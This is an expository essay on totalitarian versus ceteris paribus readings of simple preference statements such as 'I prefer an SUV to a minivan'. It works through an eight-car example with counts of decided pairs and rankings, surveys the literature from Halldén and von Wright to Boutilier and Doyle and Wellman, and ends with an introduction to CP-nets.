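# Ceteris paribus and totalitarian readings of a simple preference statement

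## Whole options, single features and general statements

A simple preference statement is a remark such as "I prefer an SUV to a minivan". The speaker names one feature of a car, its type, and leaves out all the others, such as price and color. Logicians have studied such comparisons since Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) begins its history. Computer scientists took them up later because someone who builds a shopping site or a software assistant needs to know what the customer wants, and a customer will make a remark like this far more readily than she will rank a whole catalog.

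The remark can be read in two ways. On the *totalitarian* reading, the speaker ranks every SUV above every minivan, whatever else differs between them. On the *ceteris paribus* reading (Latin for "other things being equal"), she only ranks an SUV above a minivan that is otherwise the same. Suppose a dealer has a cheap minivan and an expensive SUV. On the totalitarian reading, she has said she prefers the SUV. On the ceteris paribus reading, she hasn't said which of the two she prefers, because they also differ in price. A dealer who wrongly assumes the totalitarian reading may push the expensive SUV on someone who would have been happier with the minivan. One who wrongly assumes the ceteris paribus reading keeps asking about something the customer thinks she has settled.

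### Eight cars

An *option* is one fully described thing to choose, such as a particular car with all its features (many papers say "outcome"). An *attribute* is a feature that takes one of several values, such as a price that may be low or high. An option is "fully described" when it has a value for every attribute on a chosen list. *Efficient and non-parametric reasoning over user preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2007) gives the example of a used-car catalog that doesn't list the number of previous owners. Two cars that differ only in that number are the same option in the catalog, even if a buyer cares about the difference.

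A *preference order* is a person's ranking of all the options from best to worst. It can contain ties, and it can have gaps, meaning pairs of options that the person doesn't rank against each other. It must be transitive, so a person who ranks one car above a second and the second above a third also ranks the first above the third.

The example used throughout is a set of cars with three attributes, each with two values: type (SUV or minivan), price (low or high) and transmission (automatic or manual). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cars. There are four SUVs and four minivans, with one of each type for every combination of price and transmission. The eight cars form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If the speaker can compare every pair and has no ties, her preference order is one of 8! = 40,320 possible strict rankings. The counts below assume such a ranking.

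Real catalogs have many more pairs to compare. Ten attributes with two values each already give 1,024 options and 523,776 pairs. *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2009), the slides of a conference tutorial, mentions a shopping site that listed 2,707 digital cameras in May 2007. That makes about 3.7 million pairs, too many for anyone to compare one at a time.

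### This car, or cars like this

The easiest remark to interpret is a comparison of two particular cars. Say the customer points at the cheap automatic minivan and tells the dealer that she prefers it to the expensive manual SUV. There is nothing to puzzle over, since both descriptions are complete. There is also not much to learn. She has decided 1 pair out of 28 and left 20,160 of the 40,320 rankings possible, exactly half. (Take any ranking that fits her remark and swap the two cars, and the result is a ranking that doesn't fit.)

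We can measure how much content a statement has by counting either the pairs it decides or the rankings it leaves possible. A pair is decided if its ranking follows from what the speaker said, even if she never mentioned the two cars together. If she adds that she prefers the expensive manual SUV to the expensive manual minivan, a third comparison follows by transitivity, so her two remarks decide 3 pairs. All the other pairs are *undecided pairs*.

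The same number of decided pairs can leave different numbers of possible rankings. Three decided pairs leave 6,720 rankings if they form a chain of three cars, as here, but only 5,040 if they have no car in common. The count of pairs is more useful to a dealer who wants to know whether he can choose between two given cars for the customer, while the count of rankings measures how far he still is from knowing her whole order.

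He learns the full order slowly if he can only ask about particular pairs of cars. Eight cars can be ranked in 40,320 ways, and each answer to "this one or that one?" may rule out no more than half of the rankings that remain. Fifteen answers can distinguish at most 32,768 rankings, so in the worst case he needs at least 16. People also find such questions hard when each option is better on some attributes. Brafman and Domshlak's slides give the example of comparing a four-star hotel near a beach in Cuba, with a health club and breakfast, to a five-star hotel in the center of Barcelona with four swimming pools.

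A *general statement* expresses a preference about classes of options instead of two particular ones. For example, "I prefer an SUV to a minivan" covers several pairs of cars. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, start from the point that expressing general patterns of preference requires a language that can refer to classes of outcomes. Some remarks sound general but actually compare two complete descriptions. When a speaker says "I want a car like this, but in blue", the car on the lot supplies all the features she doesn't mention.

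Domshlak and Joachims tried to measure how much more a listener can learn from general statements than from particular comparisons, using film ratings. From each of two public collections, EachMovie and MovieLens, they took the 50 people with the most ratings and 500 films for each person, and had a program rebuild each person's ranking from a set of statements. They scored the program by the share of film pairs it put in the wrong order, where guessing would give 0.5. With general statements, the error fell to about 0.28 on EachMovie and 0.26 on MovieLens. It stayed higher with particular comparisons, even with up to 64 of them per person.

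The result is encouraging, but it makes general statements look more useful than they would be in practice. No public collection contained such statements from real people, so the two researchers had a learning algorithm extract them from the ratings. It produced rules such as a preference for thrillers from the 1980s over horror films that are not classics. Each rule therefore summarized ratings the person had already given, and the program that received it applied the same reading to every rule. A dealer has neither advantage and has to work out which cars the customer had in mind.

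"I prefer red cars to blue cars" is a grammatically clear sentence, but it leaves open which red cars the speaker would take over which blue ones. Domshlak and Joachims note that all the proposals in philosophy and AI treat a general statement as an indirect comparison between sets of options, but differ on which sets. They doubt there will ever be a single agreed answer. Logicians call a closely related difficulty the lifting problem, which is how to use a ranking of single options (or "possible worlds") to determine when one whole set ranks above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers, which differ in whether *every* member of a set has to win its comparisons or only *some* member does.

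### From what people say to what they prefer

A *reading* is a rule that determines which comparisons between options a speaker makes when she utters a general statement. *Preference Handling*, a 2008 technical report by Brafman and Domshlak, lays out a scheme for the whole field that helps show where a reading fits into learning someone's preferences. The journal version appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2009.

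The scheme has five parts. The *model* is what we want to learn, here the customer's preference order over the eight cars. The *queries* are the questions we want to use the model to answer, such as which car is best for her, which is best under a certain price, and which of two cars should come first on the page. *Algorithms* compute the answers. The *language* consists of the statements she can use to describe her preferences, since she can't give us the order itself. The *interpretation function* turns a set of those statements into a model.

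Interpretation is trivial for some languages. If the customer writes out her complete ranking, the dealer has nothing to interpret, and if she attaches a number to every car (a *value function*, with higher numbers for preferred options), he only has to sort the cars by number. But people rarely talk like that. They say that they like vanilla without saying what it is worth to them in dollars. Once the language contains general statements, somebody has to choose an interpretation function, and two dealers who hear the same words and use the same correct algorithm can recommend different cars. Between the cheap minivan and the expensive SUV, the totalitarian dealer recommends the SUV, while the ceteris paribus dealer can't rank the two and has to ask or guess.

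The function works on sets of statements because a customer rarely makes only one. A common procedure is to read each statement separately, pool the comparisons, and then add whatever follows from them by transitivity. Sometimes the pooled comparisons form a cycle, so a car would have to rank above itself. In that case no preference order fits what she said under the reading in use. The dealer may have misread her, or she may have contradicted herself.

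Brafman and Domshlak present the two readings in their slides under the heading "Dilemma of Statement Interpretation", using the SUV remark as the example. Totalitarianism means ignoring the attributes the speaker didn't mention, and ceteris paribus means holding them fixed. They also ask whether there might be something in between.

The philosopher G. H. von Wright built the ceteris paribus idea into his logic of preference in 1963, with a principle that keeps constant every factor the comparison leaves out, and Doyle and Wellman used the Latin name in a title in 1994. The origin of "totalitarian" is harder to trace. Brafman and Domshlak introduce it in their report with the words "what is called the totalitarian semantics" and cite no source, so the term may already have been in use among researchers, or they may have coined it themselves.

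The example sentence that goes with the term is older. *Unstructuring User Preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2012), first presented in 2005, already uses a remark about automatic minivans to distinguish general statements from comparisons of complete options. The word may also have appeared in a survey chapter from the same year as the report, *A Snapshot on Reasoning with Qualitative Preference Statements in AI* (2008). It is therefore safe to credit Brafman and Domshlak with pairing the two names in this tutorial, but less safe to credit them with the word.

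### What a condition does

Their report doesn't use the SUV remark to explain the readings. It uses "In a minivan I prefer automatic transmission to manual transmission", which has an extra part. "In a minivan" is a *condition*: it limits where the statement applies. Written out in the report's notation (with ≻ for "is preferred to"), the remark becomes

(type = minivan and transmission = automatic) ≻ (type = minivan and transmission = manual).

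The condition applies to both sides of the comparison, so any car that fails it is excluded. The speaker may well want a manual gearbox in an SUV, and her remark doesn't rule that out. Conditions are useful because what people want in one feature often depends on another. In an example from the same report, a buyer prefers a BMW to a Toyota if the mechanical inspection went well, and the Toyota if it went badly, because a Toyota is cheaper to fix. Without conditions, she could not express this in general statements about brands.

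Adding a condition makes the statement more specific but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Of the 28 pairs in the eight-car example, 6 consist of two minivans, and in 4 of these one minivan is automatic and the other manual. In two of the four, the prices are the same. These are *matched pairs*, meaning that the two options differ only in the attribute the statement names. Under both readings, she prefers the automatic in these pairs. In the other two pairs the prices differ, and since the speaker hasn't mentioned price, it is still unclear whether she would, for example, take an expensive automatic minivan over a cheap manual one.

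On the totalitarian reading, she prefers either automatic to either manual, so her remark decides all 4 pairs and leaves 6,720 possible rankings. On the ceteris paribus reading, it decides only the 2 matched pairs and leaves 10,080. Even the choice between the cheap automatic and the expensive manual is then undecided. Most listeners would guess that she prefers the cheap automatic, but that guess also assumes that she likes to save money, which she hasn't said.

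Another condition would remove the remaining disagreement in this example. If she says "among cheap minivans I prefer an automatic", she has mentioned all three attributes. Only one pair of cars fits the description, and the two readings agree on it, so her general statement has become a comparison of two particular cars. The readings disagree entirely because of the attributes a speaker leaves out, and with real cars she leaves out nearly all of them. In a catalog with ten two-valued attributes, "among minivans I prefer an automatic" leaves eight open. There are then 256 automatic minivans and 256 manual ones, which form 65,536 pairs, and only 256 of those pairs match on the other eight attributes.

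## The totalitarian reading: every SUV above every minivan

Kaci (2012), in *A Postulate-Based Analysis of Comparative Preference Statements*, gives an exact definition of the totalitarian reading for any statement of the form "I prefer p to q", where p and q are descriptions such as "SUV" or "cheap automatic":

for every option o that fits p but not q, and every option o′ that fits q but not p, o ≻ o′.

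The "but not" clauses make no difference to the SUV remark, since no car is both an SUV and a minivan. They matter when the two descriptions overlap. Kaci's example is a diner who prefers fish to red wine. A menu with both fits both descriptions, so without the clauses it would have to rank above itself. With the clauses, the diner ranks menus with fish and white wine above menus with meat and red wine. Halldén and von Wright both adopted this rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "expansion".

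Each of the four SUVs beats each of the four minivans, so the remark decides 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs of cars. The customer has told us nothing about the other 12 pairs, which consist of two SUVs or two minivans. The SUVs can fill the top four places in 4! = 24 orders, and the minivans can fill the bottom four in 24, which leaves 24 × 24 = 576 of the 40,320 rankings, or one in 70. If the dealer could only ask about particular pairs, he might need seven answers or more to narrow the rankings this much, since halving 40,320 six times still leaves 630.

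The customer's remark still decides slightly more than half of the pairs in a larger catalog. With ten two-valued attributes, there are 512 SUVs and 512 minivans, and the remark decides 262,144 of the 523,776 pairs. Adding a condition greatly reduces the number of pairs decided, which is why "in a minivan I prefer an automatic" decided only 4 of the 28 pairs in the smaller catalog.

A dealer can quickly test whether a customer really has such an order by asking if she would take her least favorite SUV on the lot over her favorite minivan. If she would, all 16 comparisons follow, and Kaci also states the definition in terms of worst and best options. A customer who mentioned SUVs in passing may well hesitate at the question.

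### Strong preference in Boutilier's logic

Kaci calls this reading "strong semantics". An earlier paper by da Silva Neves and Kaci, *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (2009), uses the related term "strong preferences" and credits the notion to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. Boutilier uses the notion more narrowly than the credit suggests.

Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, develops a logic that lets an artificial agent work out its goals from what a user tells it. He had already published parts of it that year in a conference paper, *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*. He calls the totalitarian reading "strict preference". It applies when something is more desirable than its absence "no matter what other circumstances hold", and his example is that deliveries to a certain customer must be on time.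 Under his formula, if a delivery is on time in some situation, it is also on time in every situation that ranks at least as high. Every situation with a late delivery therefore ranks below every situation with an on-time one.

Boutilier compares a proposition with its negation, while our customer compares two values of an attribute. The difference doesn't matter for the eight cars here, because every car that isn't an SUV is a minivan. If the lot also had sedans, a strict preference for SUVs would rank SUVs above sedans too, even though the customer hasn't mentioned sedans.

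More importantly, Boutilier's logic centers on a weaker statement than strict preference, "ideally B, given A", which concerns only the best situations in which A holds. (Da Silva Neves and Kaci also cite him for a best-case reading.) He keeps strict preference for wishes that hold whatever else happens. He is a fair source for the concept, but not for applying it whenever someone says "I prefer".

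### Speakers who mean it

Some speakers mean that they prefer every option of one kind to every option of the other. Brafman and Domshlak consider "I prefer any vegetarian dish to any meat dish" easy to interpret, and the word "any" on both sides supports their view. The speaker's motive often supports the totalitarian reading too. Someone who avoids meat on moral or religious grounds won't choose a meat dish because it comes with a better dessert. A car buyer who never learned to drive a manual will rank every automatic above every manual, however cheap the manual is.

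People call such features deal-breakers, but a deal-breaker can go further than the totalitarian reading. The buyer may prefer buying no car to buying a manual, and a ranking of eight cars can't express that. The order of the worse outcomes also still matters because, as Boutilier points out, events beyond an agent's control may bring them about. If a delivery is going to be late anyway, the user presumably still prefers a day late to a week late.

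Da Silva Neves and Kaci use a case like this to argue against the ceteris paribus reading. Suppose a vegetarian who evidently eats fish says she prefers fish to meat. On the ceteris paribus reading, we can't infer from this whether she prefers fish followed by cake or meat followed by ice cream, because the desserts differ. But she would prefer any meal with fish to any meal with meat.

This shows that a cautious listener can miss most of what a speaker wants, but it tells us less about the sentence itself. We know how the vegetarian ranks the meals because we know she is a vegetarian. A diner without her principles can say the same words and still choose the meat if she dislikes cake. The cautious listener's knowledge of the vegetarian is incomplete but not wrong, since she does prefer fish when the rest of the meal is the same.

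A speaker can make the totalitarian reading explicit. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021), which compares formal languages for stating preferences, gives the example "I would rather go now, irrespective of the other attributes". Its notation has a "free part", which lists the attributes that may differ between the two options without affecting the comparison. Putting every unmentioned attribute in the free part gives the totalitarian reading, and leaving it empty gives the ceteris paribus one. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) instead lists the attributes that must be equal, so an empty list gives the totalitarian reading.

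Anyone who writes in these languages has to fill in the slot. English doesn't require this, although speakers can use "any", "no matter what" or "irrespective" to serve the same purpose. *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems* (Patel, 2016) collects sentence templates meant to detect from a speaker's wording which reading applies.

### Two ordinary remarks that contradict each other

Suppose the customer makes a second remark: "I prefer a low price to a high one." Nobody would find this surprising from someone who likes SUVs. But look at what happens to an expensive SUV and a cheap minivan if the dealer gives both remarks the totalitarian reading:

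1. She prefers every SUV to every minivan, so she prefers the expensive SUV to the cheap minivan.
2. She prefers every cheap car to every expensive car, so she prefers the cheap minivan to the expensive SUV.
3. By transitivity, she prefers the expensive SUV to itself, which is impossible.

The two remarks conflict on four of the 28 pairs, since each of the two expensive SUVs can be paired with either of the two cheap minivans. One such pair is enough to rule out every ranking, so adding the second remark reduces the number of possible rankings from 576 to zero.

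The proof works for any two attributes that combine freely. Suppose a speaker prefers a to a′ on one attribute and b to b′ on the other, without conditions. Some option has a and b′, and another has a′ and b. The preference for a requires the first to rank above the second, and the preference for b requires the reverse. Kaci makes the same point with a diner who prefers fish to meat and white wine to red, since fish with red wine and meat with white would each have to rank above the other. So on the totalitarian reading, a person who states one such preference can't consistently state another about a different attribute. Kaci reports that critics have found strong semantics "too requiring" for this reason. Two such preferences don't conflict when they are read ceteris paribus.

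The contradiction depends on the assumption of free combination. If the lot has no expensive SUVs, the dealer can rank the cheap SUVs first, then the cheap minivans, then the expensive minivans. But the customer's two remarks are then consistent only because of the current stock, and they will contradict each other again when an expensive SUV arrives.

Conditions can also keep statements from conflicting. Da Silva Neves and Kaci give a consistent set of three: with fish the diner prefers white wine to red, with meat she prefers red to white, and with red wine she prefers cake to ice cream. Each statement covers few enough menus that the comparisons never form a cycle. But conditions don't help a speaker who states a rule and then an exception. Kaci considers a diner who prefers fish to meat, except that with red wine she prefers meat. The rule puts fish with red wine above meat with red wine,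 and the exception reverses that order. The ceteris paribus reading has this problem too. Exceptions are common in instructions. In one of Boutilier's examples, a company wants to deliver parts within 24 hours unless the customer's account is past due, but still wants to if that customer is important enough.

### Putting one remark first

The natural reply is that the customer's two remarks aren't equally important. If she cares more about the type of car than the price, the dealer should sort the cars by type first, then sort cars of the same type by price. This is a *lexicographic* order, named after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter, then by their second when the first letters match. Boutilier also mentions that strict preferences can be combined and prioritized.

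Putting type first removes the contradiction. The order from the top is then cheap SUVs, expensive SUVs, cheap minivans, expensive minivans. Each group has two cars, so 24 of the 28 pairs are now settled and 16 rankings remain possible. If the customer adds that she prefers an automatic, and the dealer gives this preference the lowest priority, he gets a complete ranking of the eight cars.

But only the top remark keeps its totalitarian reading. The SUV remark still decides 16 pairs. The price remark would decide 16 by itself, but here it decides 8 because it applies only to cars of the same type. The transmission remark, in last place, decides the remaining 4. These are matched pairs, with the same type and price, so the transmission remark ends up with exactly the ceteris paribus reading.

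The dealer also had to decide which remark took priority, because the customer never told him. With price first, the order is cheap SUVs, cheap minivans, expensive SUVs, expensive minivans. This fits her two remarks as well as the order with type first, and the two orders differ on exactly the four pairs that caused the contradiction. Three remarks allow six priority orders, and ten allow 3,628,800. People don't always start with what matters most, so the dealer couldn't reliably infer her priorities from the order in which she spoke.

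She could supply the missing information by saying "I'd rather have an SUV than a low price". Under the expansion rule, this compares SUVs that aren't cheap with cheap cars that aren't SUVs, which again gives the four disputed pairs. She could also say the reverse without taking back either of her earlier remarks, so those remarks didn't include a priority. Designers of preference languages treat priority as a separate input. Brafman and Domshlak give the example of a passenger who says that the choice of airline matters more to her than the seat on a night flight in business class. *CRISNER* (2015), which describes a program for reasoning about preferences, mentions two languages, TCP-nets and CP-theories, in which a user can state that one attribute is more important than others. The less important attributes may then vary freely in the comparison.

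Some customers' preferences don't fit any priority order. For example, a customer who likes SUVs, low prices and automatics might give up the SUV for a minivan that is both cheaper and automatic, but not for a minivan with only one of these advantages. Type can't come first, because she would take the cheap automatic minivan over the expensive manual SUV. Price can't come first either, because a lower price alone wouldn't make her choose the minivan, and the same is true of transmission. She is reasonably weighing advantages against each other, which a lexicographic order doesn't allow, however large the saving on the minivan.

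### What her silence about price tells the dealer

Brafman and Domshlak accept that the totalitarian reading is sometimes reasonable but think that in general it "assumes too much about the information communicated by the statement". They don't spell the argument out. It could go like this:

1. The customer named the type of car and nothing else.
2. In 12 of the 16 pairs that the totalitarian reading decides, the cars also differ in price, transmission or both. To rank all of these by type, she must let type override every other difference.
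3. A customer can sincerely say that she prefers an SUV without letting type override everything. The one who would switch to a cheap automatic minivan can say it.
4. A listener shouldn't credit a speaker with a preference that she could lack while sincerely saying what she said.
5. So the dealer shouldn't adopt the totalitarian reading of a bare remark.

The fourth premise is the most open to attack. Applied strictly, it would rule out even the ceteris paribus reading, since someone can sincerely say she prefers SUVs and still want a minivan in some unusual case. Listeners routinely infer more than the bare minimum, and they are usually right to. The premise needs a weaker form, such as not crediting a speaker with preferences that many sincere speakers lack. How many speakers lack them is an empirical question.

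A defender of the totalitarian reading can reply that the customer would have mentioned price or transmission if she cared about them, so neither makes a difference to her. If we grant this, the totalitarian reading follows, even for the expensive manual SUV and the cheap automatic minivan. She is indifferent between that minivan and an expensive manual one, and even a cautious listener agrees that she prefers the SUV to the expensive manual minivan. Boutilier makes a similar assumption for his agent. He argues that users are indifferent to many things, so assuming that they have only the preferences they state saves them effort.

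I don't think the reply can bear this much weight.

It would also make all four SUVs equally good, so the dealer could hand her an expensive one while a cheap one with the same transmission stood next to it. And it stops working once she makes her second remark, because asking for a low price shows that her earlier silence about price wasn't indifference. Treating silence as indifference also caused the contradiction, because the SUV remark then implies that price doesn't matter to her, and the price remark implies that type doesn't.

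How much the dealer can infer from her silence about price depends on what he asked. If he asked "SUV or minivan?", she could answer without mentioning price. If he asked her to list everything that matters to her in a car, he can infer more from her leaving price out. Even then, a car has dozens of attributes, and people tend to skip the ones they think are obvious. Brafman and Domshlak note that most people prefer the cheaper of two otherwise similar options. A customer may leave out price because she assumes the dealer already knows she would rather pay less.

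## The ceteris paribus reading: options that differ only in the feature named

On the ceteris paribus reading, the dealer applies the customer's remark only to cars that cost the same and have the same transmission, so he doesn't have to guess what her silence about price means.

To state the rule exactly, we can write an option as (x, w). Here x is its value on the attribute the speaker names, and w lists its values on all the other attributes. A cheap automatic SUV has "SUV" as its x and "cheap, automatic" as its w. If a speaker prefers x to x′, the two readings are:

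- totalitarian: (x, w) ≻ (x′, w′) for every w and every w′
- ceteris paribus: (x, w) ≻ (x′, w) for every w

The ceteris paribus reading puts the same w on both sides. Price and transmission combine in four ways, so the SUV remark makes four comparisons:

- cheap automatic SUV ≻ cheap automatic minivan
- cheap manual SUV ≻ cheap manual minivan
- expensive automatic SUV ≻ expensive automatic minivan
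- expensive manual SUV ≻ expensive manual minivan

No car appears in two of these matched pairs, so each pair halves the number of possible rankings, leaving 8!/2⁴ = 2,520. These include all 576 rankings that fit the totalitarian reading. The gap between the readings grows quickly with the size of the catalog. With ten two-valued attributes, the ceteris paribus reading fixes the order of 512 of the 523,776 pairs, or one in 1,023, while the totalitarian reading fixes about half.

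In this definition, "other things being equal" covers every w, including bad or unusual shared values, and not just some normal background such as an average price. The customer has therefore claimed that she prefers the SUV when both cars are cheap and also when both are expensive. If she would rather have the minivan when both cars are expensive manuals, her remark is false on this reading, even if the other three comparisons hold.

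Brafman and Domshlak call the ceteris paribus reading probably the most conservative natural reading, and therefore the least likely to lead a listener to unwarranted conclusions. That is fair in comparison with the totalitarian reading, but a listener who adopts the ceteris paribus reading still attributes four comparisons to a customer who may have had only one or two in mind.

McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, give the example of someone who needs a programming tutor and prefers, other things being equal, one who got an A in Software Engineering. Tutors p and q both live in Cambridge and got an A in Computer Systems, and neither has graduated or will work on Tuesdays. They differ only in that p got an A in Software Engineering and q didn't, so the preference statement ranks p above q. Tutor r got an A in neither course, but has graduated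 and will work on Tuesdays. The statement doesn't rank p against r, because they also differ in other features. The totalitarian reading would rank p above r because of the Software Engineering grade alone.

### From von Wright to contextual equivalence

Halldén and von Wright both discussed how to make sense of "other things being equal", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Von Wright explained the expansion rule, which compares p without q to q without p, by asking what changes the speaker would welcome. Suppose a buyer says she would rather have a sunroof than heated seats. What this means depends on the car she has now:

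- If it has both, she would sooner lose the heated seats than the sunroof.
- If it has only the sunroof, she wouldn't swap it for heated seats.
- If it has only heated seats, she would swap them for a sunroof.
- If it has neither, she would sooner gain the sunroof.

Each time, she is choosing between a car with only the sunroof and a car with only the heated seats. Doyle and Wellman give a second reason for the rule. If both cars have a sunroof, the only question left is whether heated seats are worth having, which her remark didn't address.

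Von Wright himself added the principle that holds the unmentioned factors constant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "amplification". For any factor r that the comparison leaves out, "p over q" is equivalent to two statements together: "p and r over q and r", and "p and not-r over q and not-r". Applying this to the SUV remark with a low price as r gives one comparison between cheap cars and one between expensive cars. Applying it again with an automatic transmission as r splits each comparison in two, giving the four matched pairs.

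The principle works only if r is outside the comparison. If we substitute p for r, the second statement compares something that is both p and not-p. Logicians usually want their principles to hold for any sentence substituted for a letter, so most later systems omit amplification.

The idea reached computer science through planning programs, which search for a series of actions that achieves a goal. These programs traditionally divide possible results into those that achieve the goal and those that don't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, considered a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Results with bananas can differ in how long the monkey took to get them, whether it slipped on a peel, and even whether it wins the lottery ten years later, so many results with bananas are worse than many without. Wellman and Doyle defined a goal as a feature that makes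 a result at least as good as an otherwise identical result without it. Their definition compares having a feature with lacking it, but doesn't cover comparisons between two different features.

Later that year, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, extended the definition to any two propositions and gave rules of inference for it. They also explained why a logic of goals needs the ceteris paribus restriction. Their logic uses "at least as good as" instead of "better than", so two totalitarian statements force ties instead of contradicting each other. Doyle and Wellman later illustrated the problem with jobs. If someone prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours, the totalitarian reading makes a well-paid job with long hours exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours, so she can't consistently add that she prefers the well-paid one.

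In the 1991 logic, what counted as "equal" depended on the vocabulary used to describe the options, because the logic held equal every basic sentence that p and q don't depend on. Doyle and Wellman addressed this weakness in 1994 by making the notion of sameness an explicit part of the theory. Their *contextual equivalence* is a rule that sorts the options into groups, given the propositions under comparison, and allows comparisons only within a group. For the SUV remark, we can sort the eight cars into four pairs, one for each combination of price and transmission. Someone has to supply the groups, but they don't have to come from a list of attributes, so the theory also covers cases where no such list exists.

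### Preferential independence

Some customers can't truthfully state a ceteris paribus preference for either type of car. If a customer wants an SUV when both cars are cheap and a minivan when both are expensive, then "I prefer an SUV" and "I prefer a minivan" are both false of her.

What she lacks is *preferential independence*. An attribute is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of its values stays the same whatever fixed values the others take. In symbols, with ⪰ for "ranks at least as high as", any values x and x′ and any backgrounds w and w′ must satisfy

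(x, w) ⪰ (x′, w) if and only if (x, w′) ⪰ (x′, w′).

A true, unconditional ceteris paribus statement implies this condition for the two values it compares. If the customer prefers the SUV to the minivan against every background, then the SUV ranks at least as high as the minivan against both w and w′, and the minivan ranks at least as high as the SUV against neither. The condition therefore holds whichever of the two we call x. If the lot also has sedans, her remark doesn't guarantee anything about them. She might prefer a sedan to a minivan only when both are cheap.

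Preferential independence of type doesn't imply a preference for the SUV, since it also holds when someone always prefers the minivan in a matched pair. Of the 40,320 rankings of the eight cars, 2,520 always favor the SUV in a matched pair and 2,520 always favor the minivan, so type is preferentially independent in only one ranking out of eight. Real preferences are presumably more regular than a random ranking. Brafman and Domshlak expect a good deal of independence in many domains, but they argue from examples, not data.

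Independence can run in one direction only. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, a buyer considers two attributes, price and brand, and ranks four cars like this:

cheap Toyota ≻ cheap BMW ≻ expensive BMW ≻ expensive Toyota.

She prefers the cheaper car within each brand, so price is preferentially independent of brand. But she prefers the Toyota among cheap cars and the BMW among expensive ones, so brand isn't preferentially independent of price. She can truthfully say "I prefer a low price to a high one", but she needs two conditional statements to describe her preference between brands.

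Ceteris paribus statements correspond slightly less closely to preferential independence in the earliest papers, because those papers allow ties. Under Wellman and Doyle's definition, an SUV can be a strict goal for a customer who prefers SUVs to other cars when both are cheap and is indifferent when both are expensive. Her preference never reverses, but the usual definition of preferential independence would also require it to hold among expensive cars.

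### Chaining one remark to the next

Suppose the customer adds that she prefers a low price to a high one. This contradicts her remark about SUVs on the totalitarian reading, but is consistent with it on the ceteris paribus reading, where it adds four new comparisons, each between two cars of the same type and transmission.

Together, the two remarks also support conclusions that neither supports alone. The cheap automatic SUV beats the expensive automatic SUV, because only the price differs. The expensive automatic SUV beats the expensive automatic minivan, because only the type differs. By transitivity, the cheap automatic SUV beats the expensive automatic minivan. McGeachie and Doyle represent this as a graph with a point for every option and an arrow for every direct comparison. One option ranks above another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

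If she adds a third remark, that she prefers an automatic to a manual, the dealer can build longer chains:

| Remarks so far | Matched pairs | Pairs added by chaining | Undecided pairs | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUV over minivan | 4 | 0 | 24 | 2,520 |
| and low price over high | 8 | 2 | 18 | 280 |
| and automatic over manual | 12 | 7 | 9 | 48 |

The 280 orders come from counting the automatics and the manuals separately. Among the four automatics, the cheap SUV is best and the expensive minivan is worst, but the two cars in the middle can come in either order, which gives 2 orders. The four manuals also have 2 orders. Neither remark compares an automatic with a manual, so the two groups can interleave in any of 70 ways, and 2 × 2 × 70 = 280. So after two remarks, the dealer can't even conclude that she prefers the cheap automatic SUV to the expensive manual minivan. The SUV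 has both features she asked for, but the transmissions differ, and she might want a manual more than anything else.

The third remark settles that pair and brings the total to 19 of 28 pairs. The expensive SUV and the cheap minivan remain undecided, whatever their transmissions. Doyle and colleagues prove that, for a set of unconditional preferences about separate features, one option must rank at least as high as another if it has all the wanted features that the other has and they agree on everything the speaker left out. Any other pair can be ranked either way without contradicting her. The expensive SUV and the cheap minivan are such a pair because the SUV lacks the wanted price and the minivan lacks the wanted type.

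This reading allows for customers who weigh advantages against each other. Someone who would give up an SUV only for a minivan that is both cheaper and automatic can sincerely make all three remarks, and her preference order is one of the 48. But the dealer learns less from the remarks. He knows she prefers the cheap automatic SUV to all seven other cars, so he can sell it to her immediately if it is in stock. If he has just sold it, he can't rank the three cars that each lack one wanted feature.

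Chaining decides a much smaller share of pairs in a larger catalog. If a customer states a preference about each of ten two-valued attributes, chaining decides 3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰ = 58,025 pairs, about 11% of the total, compared with 68% for the eight cars. The share is lower because two options picked at random will usually each have some advantage over the other.

Chains also need intermediate options. Doyle and Wellman describe a population in which people are tall or medium in height and thin or trim in build, except for one group who are both short and fat. Taller is better, and so is thinner. These two preferences don't imply that the short, fat people should come last, even though that seems obvious. Nobody is short and trim, so there is no matched pair to start the chain. Doyle and Wellman suggest including enough options, "real or fictitious", to complete it, which for a dealer would mean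 including cars he doesn't stock.

### CP-nets: adding conditions

When an attribute isn't independent, the speaker can often fix her statement by rewording it. Wellman and Doyle discuss someone who wants to wear a raincoat out in the rain but not otherwise. She could name a more basic goal, such as staying dry, or add a condition, saying that in the rain she prefers to wear a raincoat.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, turned remarks with conditions into a practical tool. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, is a diagram that shows which attributes affect a person's preferences about which others, with a table of preferences for each attribute. Suppose the customer makes these four remarks:

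1. I prefer an SUV to a minivan.
2. I prefer a low price to a high one.
3. In an SUV I prefer a manual to an automatic.
4. In a minivan I prefer an automatic to a manual.

The dealer starts with the graph. He draws a node for each attribute and asks, for each one, which other attributes could change her preference. Only transmission depends on anything, so he draws a single arrow, from type to transmission. Type is then a *parent* of transmission. Next he fills in a table for each node, with one line for every combination of values its parents can take:

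| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Type | none | SUV ≻ minivan |
| Price | none | low ≻ high |
| Transmission | type | in an SUV: manual ≻ automatic; in a minivan: automatic ≻ manual |

He gives every line the ceteris paribus reading. For example, the third line for the SUV holds type fixed at "SUV" and applies at either price. In general, the net requires the customer's preferences to satisfy *conditional preferential independence*: once an attribute's parents have fixed values, her ranking of that attribute's values can't depend on anything else.

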